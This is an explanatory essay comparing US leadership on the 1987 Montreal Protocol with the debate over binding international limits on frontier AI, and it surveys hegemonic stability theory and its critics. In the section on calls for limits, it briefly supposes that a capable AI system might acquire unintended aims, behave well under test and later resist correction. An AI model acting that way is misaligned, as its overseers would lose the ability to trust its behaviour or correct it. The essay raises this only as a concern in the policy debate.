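# United States leadership on ozone and its pursuit of dominance in AI

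## Ozone depletion, advanced AI and the problem of common limits

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, set binding cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. CFCs destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. The United States pressed other governments to accept the cuts, and the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified US documents, has shown that President Ronald Reagan overruled members of his cabinet to do so. Every country has since joined the treaty.

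Advanced AI has prompted calls for a similar treaty. The United States, the strongest state, led the effort on ozone, but since 2023 its policy has aimed at staying ahead of rivals in AI, and it has opposed binding international limits. Both cases pose much the same practical problem. A limit protects everyone only if most of those able to break it accept it, and each of them would rather the others went first.

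### How CFCs destroy ozone

Scientists measure the ozone layer in Dobson units, with 100 units equal to a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ordinary surface pressure and temperature. Over the South Pole on 17 October 2026, the reading fell to 105, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, and the results include skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, according to UNEP, the United Nations environment agency.

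Manufacturers liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing. That is also what makes them dangerous. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases ended up after they left the can, and found no obvious way for the lower atmosphere to get rid of them. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air cannot break them apart. They drift upwards instead. At 20 to 40 kilometres, harsher ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, and the chlorine attacks ozone in two steps:

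Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these steps turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, leaving the chlorine atom unchanged and able to repeat the cycle. NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022) describes chlorine as a catalyst. NOAA's *20 Questions* (2010) estimates that a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

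The Irvine chemists also estimated the timing, which matters as much for politics as for chemistry. They put the atmospheric lifetime of the two main CFCs at 40 to 150 years. If production held at its early-1970s rate, concentrations would climb to 10 to 30 times what they were then. Because the gases take time to reach the stratosphere, any damage would keep getting worse for a while after someone noticed it, even if production fell.

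Nobody had yet observed the predicted loss. The chemists had included only reactions between gases in their calculations, and said that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might behave on the surface of particles. A decade later, models of the atmosphere at 30 degrees north still suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another ten years.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), of the British Antarctic Survey, reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. Because winds in the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, they looked for a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold made the region unusually sensitive to chlorine. By 1984 the ozone layer over the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story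 behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Jonathan Shanklin had begun comparing old readings with new ones expecting that they would match and that the public could keep using spray cans.

Satellites soon showed that the hole covered some 20 million square kilometres. The 1974 calculation had left out reactions on surfaces, which were key to the hole's formation. In the Antarctic winter the ozone layer cools below −78°C and clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from CFCs into an active form that destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring. The theory was therefore right that CFCs destroy ozone but underestimated the damage, at least over the pole.

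### What governments agreed at Montreal

The treaty set each country's limits relative to its own past levels. Its terms, published in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), took effect on 1 January 1989. From July 1989 a member could consume no more of the five main CFCs than it had in 1986. The ceiling dropped to 80 per cent of the 1986 figure from July 1993, and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Similar ceilings applied to production, with small additional allowances. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer to comply.

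Other articles restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. Exporting to non-members also became unattractive from 1993. A country's "consumption" was defined as its production plus imports minus exports, but exports to non-members could no longer be subtracted, so every tonne shipped to them counted against the exporter's own quota.

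The members could also tighten the ceilings without writing a new treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption could bind all of them, including those who voted against. Governments met again in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, and by then they were aiming to abolish CFCs. The schedule in NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* ends them completely by the close of 1995. That deadline applied to developed countries, while developing countries had until the start of 2010, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency.

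Recovery is slow, as the 1974 estimates implied it would be. On current policies, the layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a summary by the UN's weather agency (WMO). Weather can make single years misleading. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because the band of wind that traps cold air over the pole was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, told NOAA that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

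### Frontier AI and the calls for binding limits

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier model is usually ordinary within a year. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Compute matters for treaty design because inspectors could in principle count chips and find large data centres, which they cannot do with ideas or computer code.

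People who want limits on AI worry that users might misuse it. A model that finds weaknesses in a company's network so that engineers can repair them can find the same weaknesses for a thief, and knowledge that helps a biologist make a vaccine may help someone else make a pathogen. They also worry about the models themselves. Developers train a model on vast amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply inspect it to see what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. If a very capable system acquired aims that its makers did not intend, it might behave well under test and resist correction later. Some researchers think this could end in a global catastrophe. Others think that unlikely, or think that ordinary engineering will deal with the problem.

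People already use AI to attack computer systems, so the danger from misuse needs little theory. The evidence for a permanent loss of control is closer to the evidence on ozone between 1974 and 1985, when there was an argument for expecting large-scale harm but no such harm had been observed. It is weaker in that the ozone argument came with reaction rates, and instruments on the ground could track the amount of ozone overhead, measured in Dobson units, for decades. A government that doubts the risk of losing control of an AI system has no comparable measurement to wait for. However, the states at Montreal also acted before everything was settled, and the treaty's preamble calls their measures "precautionary".

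Binding limits are legally enforceable international restrictions, unlike voluntary pledges, which a company or government can drop without breaking any law. For AI, they might be a ceiling on the compute used to train one model, a ban on releasing models that fail agreed tests, or a halt to development beyond a certain level of ability. "Enforceable" has a limited meaning here, because no world police force enforces treaties. When the Montreal Protocol opened for signature, it did not even have a procedure for dealing with members that broke the rules, and left that to their first meeting. But it set numerical limits and deadlines, required yearly reports of production and trade, barred members from opting out of particular clauses, and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

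### Why one country's restraint is not enough

An intact ozone layer is a public good because nobody can be excluded from its benefit and one person's share does not reduce anyone else's. A country that keeps making CFCs gets the same protection from its neighbours' cuts as they do. Benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it is called free riding, and a country can do it without intending harm.

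Suppose there are ten equal countries, and a cut in CFCs costs the country that makes it 3 units and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. A country that cuts alone ends up 2 worse off, but if all ten cut, each ends up 7 better off. If nine have already cut, the tenth gets 7 by joining them and 9 by staying out. Each country therefore does best if the other nine act without it, and if all ten reason that way, nobody acts and nobody gains.

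Real countries are less calculating than this, and several, including the United States, restricted some uses of CFCs before there was a treaty. But those restrictions could not protect the ozone layer by themselves while other countries' production grew. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules lowered the payoff of 9 for staying out. An outsider still benefited from the repaired ozone layer, but it lost customers and suppliers.

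Safety from an AI disaster has the same structure. If one country's restraint prevents an engineered epidemic or the escape of a dangerous system, people everywhere benefit, including those in countries that showed no restraint. But one country's restraint does little if the work continues elsewhere. People almost anywhere can use a model over the internet, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on their own machines. Developers can also move to another country.

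The problem of common limits is in one way harder for AI than for ozone. CFC damage adds up tonne by tonne, so a treaty covering most of the world's consumption prevented most of the harm. The Montreal Protocol could therefore start with eleven ratifications, as long as they represented two-thirds of world consumption, and could allow poorer countries ten extra years. With AI, a single developer outside the agreement might cause all the harm it was meant to prevent. Cheating may also be harder to detect. Shanklin recalls in the UKRI account that CFC levels were recently falling more slowly than they should have been, and that investigators traced the excess to China, where the government then acted. A hidden training run, unlike a hidden CFC factory, leaves no trace in the air that the whole world can sample.

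However, far fewer organisations can build frontier AI than could make or use CFCs, so an agreement would need fewer signatories at first.

### Power over others

The two cases differ most in why governments want the technology that would be limited. Governments wanted CFCs for refrigeration and for jobs in the chemical industry, and few, if any, wanted them for power over other states. The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union did fight the second round of cuts, as the National Security Archive records, and some of that rivalry was about markets. But a country that gave up CFCs while its neighbour kept them was at worst somewhat poorer, and its neighbour did not gain the ability to defeat it in a war.

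Many governments want AI for the power it could give them through weapons, intelligence and cyberattack, and for the economic strength that supports all three. Many other uses of AI have nothing to do with power. A hospital that uses a model to read scans wants a useful service, just as a hospital that bought a CFC-cooled refrigerator in 1970 did. But the same frontier models and compute serve both purposes, so limiting one also limits the other.

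This changes the sums in the example of the ten countries in two ways. First, if a country that keeps building while the rest stop gains an edge worth 5, staying out brings it 14 instead of 9, against 7 for joining. Each country is then more tempted to cheat and more afraid that another will. Second, if one country already has a lead worth 8 and the agreement would bring all ten level, that country has 8 without the agreement and 7 with it. It would refuse a bargain that leaves the other nine better off, and it may be the only country strong enough to bring the bargain about.

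The leader's calculation changes if the rules freeze each country at its current level, as the 1987 ceilings did by using each member's own 1986 level as the base. The leader then keeps its lead, and the objection comes from countries that had hoped to catch up. The calculation also changes if the danger is much larger than assumed and the leader believes it is. A government convinced that its own laboratories might cause a catastrophe at home would have reason to restrain them whatever its rivals did. Much of the disagreement over AI limits is about whether that belief is true, and most governments do not act as though they hold it.

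Some country therefore has to do more than an equal share, by accepting limits early, paying poorer countries to join, threatening the trade of those that refuse, and spending years persuading the rest. Some scholars of international relations argue that only a dominant state will do this. In 1987 the United States took on much of this work, whatever its reasons. It is unclear who, if anyone, will do the same for an agreement on AI.

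## Hegemonic stability theory and its critics

In its bluntest form, hegemonic stability theory holds that a hegemon, a state with far more of the relevant power than any other, supplies international rules and common goods, which decay when no state is dominant. The political scientist Robert Keohane coined the name in 1980 for an idea he did not accept, according to Cohen's *A Really Big Question* (2008). Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) made the milder claim that concentrated power makes strong international rules easier to develop.

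The idea came from the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, who wrote in the 1970s, just after the postwar system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. They wanted to know why world trade and finance had run fairly smoothly under Britain in the late nineteenth century and under the United States after 1945, but badly in between. Their evidence was about tariffs and money, so applying the theory to chemicals or AI goes beyond that evidence.

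### Kindleberger and the 1930s

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and lasted so long because no country was looking after the international economic system. He thought a stable world economy needs a country that keeps its market open when others have goods they cannot sell, continues lending abroad when times are bad, and supplies emergency cash in a financial crisis. Britain had done most of this before 1914 and was still willing to after the First World War. Kindleberger blamed the system's instability on "British inability and United States unwillingness to assume responsibility for stabilizing it", and concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer".

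He had seen the opposite happen. In 1947, as a State Department official, he helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe. Cohen thinks the experience showed him how much a rich country can do when it tries.

Kindleberger treated stability as a public good. Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* that small and medium-sized countries are tempted to free ride because they know their own contribution will barely affect whether the good is supplied. A very large country's contribution can determine whether it is supplied, and that country has more to lose if it is not. Kindleberger's history therefore relies on reasoning that the economist Mancur Olson had set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

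### When one state will pay alone

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from supplying a public good even after paying the entire bill. For a state, the condition is

s × B > C

where B is the benefit to the whole world, s is the state's share of that benefit, and C is the whole cost. Put another way, the state's share must be larger than C divided by B.

Suppose acting costs 100 and benefits the world by 300. A state that receives 40 per cent of the benefit gains 120 and acts, since it is 20 ahead after paying the whole cost. The other states gain 180 between them and pay nothing. A state that receives 20 per cent would gain only 60, so it does not act alone. Two such states would gain 120 between them, so they could act together.

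The single large state can act alone, but the pair has to reach an agreement. If they split the cost evenly, each pays 50 for a benefit of 60. Each would rather the other paid for everything, but neither will pay 100 for a benefit of 60. Each therefore knows that if it pulls out, the arrangement will fail and it will lose its gain of 10. This holds the pair together as long as each can see what the other is doing. Adding a third state of the same size makes bargaining harder, because any two of the three can cover the cost and each would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay.

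The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "k-group" for the smallest set of states that gains from supplying a public good even if everyone else free rides.

Now suppose the cost rises to 150, because the good requires states to give up a technology and the power that comes with it. The large state would gain only 120, as would the pair, so neither acts, although the world as a whole would still be 150 better off. A state or group now needs half of the total benefit to cover the cost, up from a third. The large state and one of the smaller ones would still gain 180 together, so a deal remains possible, but it now has to include both of them.

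The first 100 is a bill that anyone can pay, but the extra 50 is a loss of position relative to rivals, so its size depends on what they do. Most of it disappears if the main rival also gives up the technology. If the rival does not, the loss remains however the bill is split. For goods like this, a state's size does not determine whether it will act.

### Paying for others and making others pay

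Olson's condition roughly describes Kindleberger's hegemon, a leader that bears the burden so that others need not. Gilpin and Krasner saw the hegemon as more self-interested. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin argued that the strongest states in any order set it up to serve their own interests. As power shifts, rising states try to rewrite the rules, and they keep trying for as long as they gain more than they lose.

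Krasner (1976) argues in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that a hegemon can "entice or compel" other countries to open their markets. It can offer access to its large home market, withhold aid, or undercut a weaker country's exports elsewhere. Krasner thought force was a poor way to change a middle-sized state's economic policy, but Britain used it freely on weaker states, above all in India. After 1945 the United States used its economic hold over Britain to end trade preferences within the British Empire.

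Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, calls these the carrot and stick variants, while other writers prefer "benevolent" and "coercive". The state with a 20 per cent share would not pay 100 to gain 60, but if it can make the rest of the world pay 60 of the 100, it pays 40 for a benefit of 60 and goes ahead. Coercion can therefore make up for a small stake. The other states still gain in this case, since they pay 60 for benefits worth 240. But nothing in the theory prevents a leader that can make others pay from charging them for something they hardly want. Whether a given hegemon was benevolent is a question of fact about who paid and who gained.

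Threats are also less useful to a hegemon than they look. Eichengreen modelled two countries deciding whether to devalue their currencies to win exports from each other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a devaluation moves 3 units of output from one country to the other and does 10 units of damage, which the two bear in proportion to their size. If the countries are equal in size, each would suffer 5 units of damage to gain 3, so neither devalues. If one is nine times the size of the other, the small one suffers 1 to gain 3, so it devalues. The large one could win its 3 units back by devaluing too, but it would suffer another 9 units of damage, so it does not retaliate. A hegemon is therefore unlikely to break the rules or to punish small countries that do.

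*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result in a different way. In its model, a hegemon can threaten to stop trading with countries that do not adopt its preferred standards. Only a medium-sized hegemon makes this threat. A smaller one would not get enough countries to comply, and a much larger one does not need to make the threat because its market is attractive enough that other countries adopt its standards anyway.

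### Ability and will

Krasner measured a state's power by its income per head, total output, and shares of world trade and investment. He inferred its will instead of measuring it, reasoning that a large, advanced economy gains most and loses least from open trade and so should want it. He then compared the distribution of power with the openness of trade over a century and a half.

| Period | Position of the leading economy | Trade | Does the theory fit? |
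|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | More open | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain starting to slip | Somewhat more closed | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain still slipping | More open | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States the largest and most advanced | Closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States far ahead | More open | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States slipping | More open | No |

The theory fits three of the six cases, which is a weak result, but in each of the other three, power had shifted and the leading state's policy had not followed. Britain kept to free trade after its lead had begun to shrink. The United States protected its industries after it had become the strongest economy, and later kept its markets open while its lead narrowed.

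Krasner's explanation was domestic politics. A policy strengthens the groups that benefit from it, and they defend it after it has stopped suiting the country as a whole. In Britain these groups were exporters and, above all, the bankers of the City of London. In the United States they were industries that had grown up under a century of protective tariffs. Congressional committees set American tariff rates, and almost any industry that asked them for protection could get it. The Depression shifted more of that power to the president, but the United States did not become a leader until a world war pushed it to.

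The United States actively made economic cooperation harder between the wars. Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, which set off a wave of protectionism elsewhere. Washington refused to acknowledge any link between the war debts it was collecting from Britain and France and the reparations they were collecting from Germany. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold just before a London conference meant to stabilise currencies. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) makes a similar point about security, writing that the country had become the world's largest power but did not want the leader's role of supplying global public goods.

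Krasner left open whether the United States could have imposed open trade in the 1920s if it had tried. Its share of world trade was only about 25 percent larger than its nearest rival's, and its share of investment about 50 percent larger. Britain's shares in the late nineteenth century had been about double anyone else's. The United States clearly did not try, though, which fits Kindleberger's word "unwillingness".

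A willing hegemon is a dominant state that is both able and ready to pay for a common rule or impose it. The theory is reasonably good for identifying able states, because output and trade shares can be measured. It is much less useful for predicting when such a state becomes ready. The condition s × B > C assumes that the benefit is known, but a government has to believe in the benefit of 120 before it will spend the 100. The benefit may also be spread over the whole population and several decades, while the cost falls next year on a few firms with political contacts.

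A hegemon's will and ability to lead are also linked. Eichengreen argues from monetary history that a hegemon that keeps stabilising the system tends to weaken its ability to do so.

### Snidal on small groups and who benefits

The best-known theoretical criticism is the political scientist Duncan Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), which argued that both the benevolent and coercive versions of the theory assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively to supply it. If either assumption fails, a hegemon may be unnecessary, so the theory holds only as a special case.

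The first assumption fails more often than Kindleberger allowed. A country can raise tariffs against one trading partner and not another, so governments can withhold access to open markets. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, accept this point but argue that exclusion is costly and requires a deliberate political act, which places open trade somewhere between a public and a private good. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, include the cost of exclusion in their model. Where that cost is low, states can bar free riders from the benefit. For a stable climate it is effectively infinite, because countries that did not cut their emissions still benefit from other countries' cuts. Negotiators can sometimes change this by linking a non-excludable good to a benefit they can withhold, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade rules.

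On the second assumption, the example of two 20 per cent states has already shown that a hegemon is not strictly needed. Snidal argued that a hegemon's decline can even leave the world better off, with the gains more fairly shared. The worked example shows part of the reason. If the large state's share falls from 40 to 30 per cent, its benefit falls to 90, so it will no longer pay 100 alone and the others can no longer count on it. If a 20 per cent state agrees to split the bill, the former hegemon pays 50 and has a net gain of 40, twice what it had with a 40 per cent share. Its partner's net gain is 10, compared with 60 when it rode free, so the partner would be better off if the hegemon recovered. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, found Snidal's defence of his conclusion faulty but supported the conclusion with a different model,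 in which even the hegemon can gain from its decline.

A leader's decline does not always help, because the good disappears if no partner steps forward. Stone and his co-authors find that as a leading state weakens, more countries generally cooperate but each commits less. A very large leader gathers a few countries that contribute heavily, and is more likely to build institutions. For a good that needs a minimum effort from everyone, a broad and shallow agreement could be worse than a narrow one.

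Snidal also questioned the assumption that everyone benefits from a hegemon. Part of the theory's appeal, at least in the United States, was its suggestion that American dominance had served others at American expense. Russett (1985), in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony*, replied that the goods the United States supplied had largely benefited the United States. Bussmann and Oneal (2007), in *Do Hegemons Distribute Private Goods?*, tested whether the leading state and its allies do better than other states. The leading state and its allies did not grow faster, and others were not deterred from attacking them, but they fared better in the defensive wars that followed. Bussmann and Oneal concluded that the leading state may have less influence over world affairs than most people suppose. That would weaken the coercive version of the theory as well as the benevolent one.

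### Keohane on institutions

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepted that American power had helped to create the postwar economic order but disputed the forecast that the order would fall apart as that power declined. Setting up an international institution is difficult and may require a dominant state. Once it exists, though, other states can use it with little effort and have reasons to keep it.

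Institutions help by making cheating visible. States that deal with each other year after year can punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation later, so long as they know who cheated. Cooperation between the two 20 per cent states depends on this, because each keeps contributing only if the other would otherwise leave, and that threat is empty if neither can tell whether the other has contributed. An institution that collects reports, states the rules clearly and hears disputes allows a group without a hegemon to cooperate when it otherwise could not. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, had no enforcement powers of its own, yet Stone's group credit it with making cooperation easier simply by clarifying what each member could expect. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, which treats a few great powers as a possible joint hegemon, puts even more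 weight on institutions. On its account, the powers' combined strength is not enough without an arrangement that lets them trust one another.

Keohane later recognised a limit to the argument. Testing whether institutions keep working after the hegemon has gone requires a case where it has gone, and the United States was still dominant. American output fell from 58 per cent of the rich countries' total in 1953 to about 40 per cent in 1970, and then stayed there. The political economist Susan Strange had always said that the lost hegemony was a myth, and in 2000 Keohane conceded that she had been right about his title. The trading order of the 1980s therefore showed that institutions could survive a considerable fall in the dominant state's lead, but not whether they could outlast its dominance.

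### The defenders' replies

The theory's defenders can reply that the world economy stayed open in the 1970s and 1980s because the United States was still a hegemon. In 1984 its economy was almost twice the size of the Soviet Union's, the next largest. But Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner, themselves proponents of the theory, had announced that American dominance was over and predicted disorder. If defenders can decide after a failed prediction that the United States was still a hegemon, the theory is hard to refute.

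Defenders can also argue that policy lags behind power, as Krasner had already found. Webb and Krasner concede that nobody had produced a systematic account of how long the lags should last, and without one any delay is consistent with the theory. They argue more convincingly that years of growing trade are a weak test, because Kindleberger cared less about who creates an open system than about who rescues it. The debt crisis of the early 1980s came closer to a real test, and the United States kept its market open and lent to large developing countries in trouble.

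They add that the critics overstated the original claim. Krasner had said from the start that a world of many small, advanced states could also be open to trade. Kindleberger is harder to defend against this criticism, because he argued that a stable world economy needs "one stabilizer".

Their most useful reply is that a state concerned about its security may turn down a deal that makes it richer if the deal makes a dangerous rival richer still. The debate had mostly considered absolute gains, assuming that a state cooperates if it ends up better off. After 1945 the United States opened its trade to Western Europe and Japan, even though they were catching up with it, because they were allies. It restricted exports to the Soviet bloc even though this cost American firms business that European and Japanese competitors could take. On this reading, a hegemon supplies common goods to its allies,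 and its wealth is a poor guide to how it will treat a rival. This security motive is the extra 50 in the worked example, and it is the part of the theory most relevant to a technology that governments want for power.

Broner and his co-authors recently assembled the largest body of data in the theory's favour, covering about 74,000 treaties signed since 1800, of which about 6,000 are multilateral and the rest bilateral. The dominant powers, Britain and then the United States, signed far more than their share. The link between dominance and treaty-making holds after allowing for the size of their economies and populations, which suggests that dominance has an effect apart from size. Treaty-making has also fallen sharply since the early 2000s, as China rose and the American lead shrank, and by the 2010s most countries were signing more new treaties with China than with the United States.

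This is real support, but only for a modest claim. Two hegemons in two centuries are few cases, however many treaties they signed. Counting treaties gives a minor tax agreement the same weight as one that binds the whole world, and it does not show who carried the burden. Most of the treaties signed after 1945 were economic, the field in which the theory began. Earlier treaties had already covered a lot, which may also partly explain the decline since 2000.

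The surviving version of the theory is weaker than the 1973 one. Cohen judges that neither history nor logic supports the crude claim that a hegemon is both necessary and sufficient. Stone and his colleagues call the theory thoroughly discredited, though they still think the distribution of power matters a great deal. A dominant state with a large stake makes public goods easier to supply but does not guarantee their supply, and a few states acting together can sometimes take its place.

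### The Kindleberger trap

In January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump first took office, Nye (2017) warned of two dangers involving China. One was the "Thucydides trap", in which an established power grows so afraid of a rising one that they go to war. In the other, which he named the Kindleberger trap, the rising power is too weak or not interested enough to supply public goods. The world then goes without them, as it did in the 1930s after the United States replaced Britain as the leading power but did not take over its duties.

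The political scientist Zheng Chen thought Nye had identified the wrong country as the reluctant one. According to *China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms* (2017), published by GEG, an Oxford programme on global economic governance, Chen argued that the established power was still the stronger but refused its responsibilities, while China was eager to do more but not yet capable of it. If Chen is right, the trap does not require a handover of power. One state can be able and another willing for as long as domestic politics in each allows. Both versions of the trap depend on willingness, the half of the problem that the theory explains badly, so comparing the countries' output or warships would not show which version is correct.

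### Predictions for any issue

The theory and its critics between them give several predictions that one can check against a particular issue:

- A state whose own benefit exceeds the whole cost will act early and will put up with a good deal of free riding. If no state meets that condition, nothing will happen until a small group does, and its members will insist on being able to check on one another.
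- Anything that lowers the cost, such as a cheap substitute, makes supply more likely even if the distribution of power has not changed.
- If the hegemon is coercive, there should be evidence of threats or payments, and of followers who changed course because of them. If it is benevolent, it should be paying more than its share.
- If power is what matters, a dominant state's policy should change when its lead changes. If will is what matters, policy should change when the government's view of the danger changes, or when the industries that bear the cost stop objecting, with the lead much as it was.
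- When restraint would shift power between rivals, they will refuse it even if both would be better off, and cooperation will stay among allies. A dominant state will be readier to accept a limit if its main rival accepts it too.
- Kindleberger's version predicts that rules decay once the hegemon weakens or walks away. Keohane's predicts that they last if members can still see who is complying.

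## How the United States pressed for binding CFC cuts

In the theory, a hegemon either bears the cost of a common rule itself or makes other states accept it. On ozone, the United States did some of both and also put considerable effort into persuasion. Its commitment wavered in the spring of 1987, when a treaty was close and several members of Reagan's cabinet tried to reverse the position that American diplomats had been urging on other countries. For about a month, it looked as though they might succeed.

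### From the spray-can ban to Vienna

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act against threats to the ozone layer before the science was certain. The next year the agency banned CFCs as the propellant in most spray cans. The United States, then the largest producer and user of CFCs, did this though no treaty required it, and without requiring anything of other countries in return. Militello (2019), whose history *The Battle of Montreal* relies heavily on the chief American negotiator's own book, credits the ban alone with holding world emissions level until the early 1980s. Several countries copied the ban, and American manufacturers soon found other propellants. But it did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and world consumption began to rise again.

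By then the European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, had become the largest producer of CFCs. Its main producers, France, Italy and Britain, exported many goods containing the chemicals, whereas American producers sold mostly at home. A British minister told Parliament in March 1987 that the Community's members had already agreed in 1980 on precautionary measures to limit emissions, according to Hansard (1987), the parliamentary record.

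Other countries started the push for international controls. Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland formed what became known as the Toronto Group in 1983. The United States joined late that year, after new leaders at the EPA let mid-level officials argue that other countries should accept the rules American industry already had. The group wanted other countries to give up CFC spray cans, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side's proposal was close to its own existing rule and would have cost its own firms little. Early in 1985 the Toronto Group combined the two ideas so that everybody would have had to do something new, but the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

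Forty-three countries met in Vienna in March 1985 with a convention almost ready but no agreed limits on CFCs to put in it. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) attributes this to the gap between the American proposal for a total ban on CFC aerosols and a European offer to cut them by 30 per cent. The Vienna Convention committed its members to research, monitoring and suitable protective measures, but it named no chemicals. The United States achieved more with a separate resolution, which the conference passed. It asked UNEP to restart the talks and aim for a legally binding protocol in 1987, which gave governments a date to prepare for.

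Officials in Washington disagreed even about signing the convention. Allen Wallis, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, advised Secretary of State George Shultz to hold off on signing. He correctly expected the convention to lead to international regulation, which he thought would undercut Reagan's deregulation at home. Militello says the United States signed anyway because of pressure from business representatives. Twenty months later, Wallis himself approved the instructions for negotiating binding cuts, acting on Shultz's behalf.

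### An opening bid of 95 per cent

Officials called those instructions Circular 175, after the department's procedure for authorising treaty talks. Richard Benedick (1987), the chief American negotiator, later attached the main passages to his briefing *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The instructions, dated 28 November 1986, set out an early freeze on the most damaging chemicals, scheduled cuts that might reach 95 per cent, and regular reviews of the science that could change the timetable or the list of chemicals.

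John Negroponte, the assistant secretary who asked for the authority, gave three reasons for seeking near-elimination. Nobody could say what level of emissions was safe, so he wanted a margin of safety while research continued. He also wanted to give firms a strong reason to develop substitutes. Finally, near-elimination would make it easier to avoid a dispute over fairness. Under a permanent cap, developing countries could claim a share of the world market and would fight for it, but a share of a disappearing market would be worth little. Negroponte estimated that the United States, Japan and the Community accounted for about 90 per cent of world production and consumption, so an agreement among them would cover most of the problem, at least at first.

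The formal talks opened in December 1986. The American draft contained a freeze at 1986 levels followed by cuts of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, and the negotiators told other delegations that the figures and dates were open to bargaining. Congress and environmental groups still took them as a commitment, according to Militello. This made the proposal hard to withdraw quietly.

### The embassy campaign and the trade threat

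Negotiators met again in Vienna in February 1987 and in Geneva at the end of April. The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union at first wanted to control only the two main CFCs. European negotiators stressed the gaps in the science, doubted that substitutes would be practical, and warned that controls would lower living standards. European companies wanted more time before replacing old products and argued that the United States was trying to pass on losses from its own 1978 ban.

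The State Department responded with a campaign run largely through its embassies. Diplomats lobbied foreign governments, and American scientists explained the research abroad. The department also encouraged American environmental groups to get their European and Japanese counterparts to press their own governments. Senior officials, including EPA head Lee Thomas and Shultz's deputy, John Whitehead, made the case in person. At Reagan's suggestion, the G7 leaders acknowledged ozone depletion as a shared problem at their June summit.

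By the end of the April round, the chairman of the talks had a draft close to American aims. It would freeze the main CFCs at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's start and cut them by 20 per cent two years after that. The draft included two options for a further 30 per cent cut, which would either need confirmation by a majority of members or take effect unless two-thirds voted to stop it.

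There is reasonable evidence that persuasion helped. The Community, which had offered only a cap on capacity in 1984, was now proposing a freeze and an automatic 20 per cent cut, and had agreed to consider a further 30 per cent. Benedick reported that West Germany and Japan had told the Americans they were rethinking their positions because of earlier high-level approaches. He was defending his own policy when he wrote that, and had good reason to emphasize its success. But he also reported that both governments were worried that Washington was about to change its mind, which suggests that the American position mattered to them.

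Members of Congress drafted bills threatening trade restrictions against countries that refused to share the burden of cutting CFCs. Other bills would have cut American use by up to 95 per cent regardless of what other countries did. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for a prompt, automatic reduction of at least half. Militello records the drafting of the sanctions but names no government that gave way because of them, so the case that Washington coerced the Europeans through trade is weaker than the case that it persuaded them.

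The treaty itself also included a trade rule for all members to apply. American officials wanted to give other countries a reason to join and to keep firms in non-member countries from taking business from firms that had accepted the limits. In May 1987 the delegations broadly agreed to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, but they had not agreed on restricting exports, goods that contained CFCs, goods made using CFCs, or sales of the technology.

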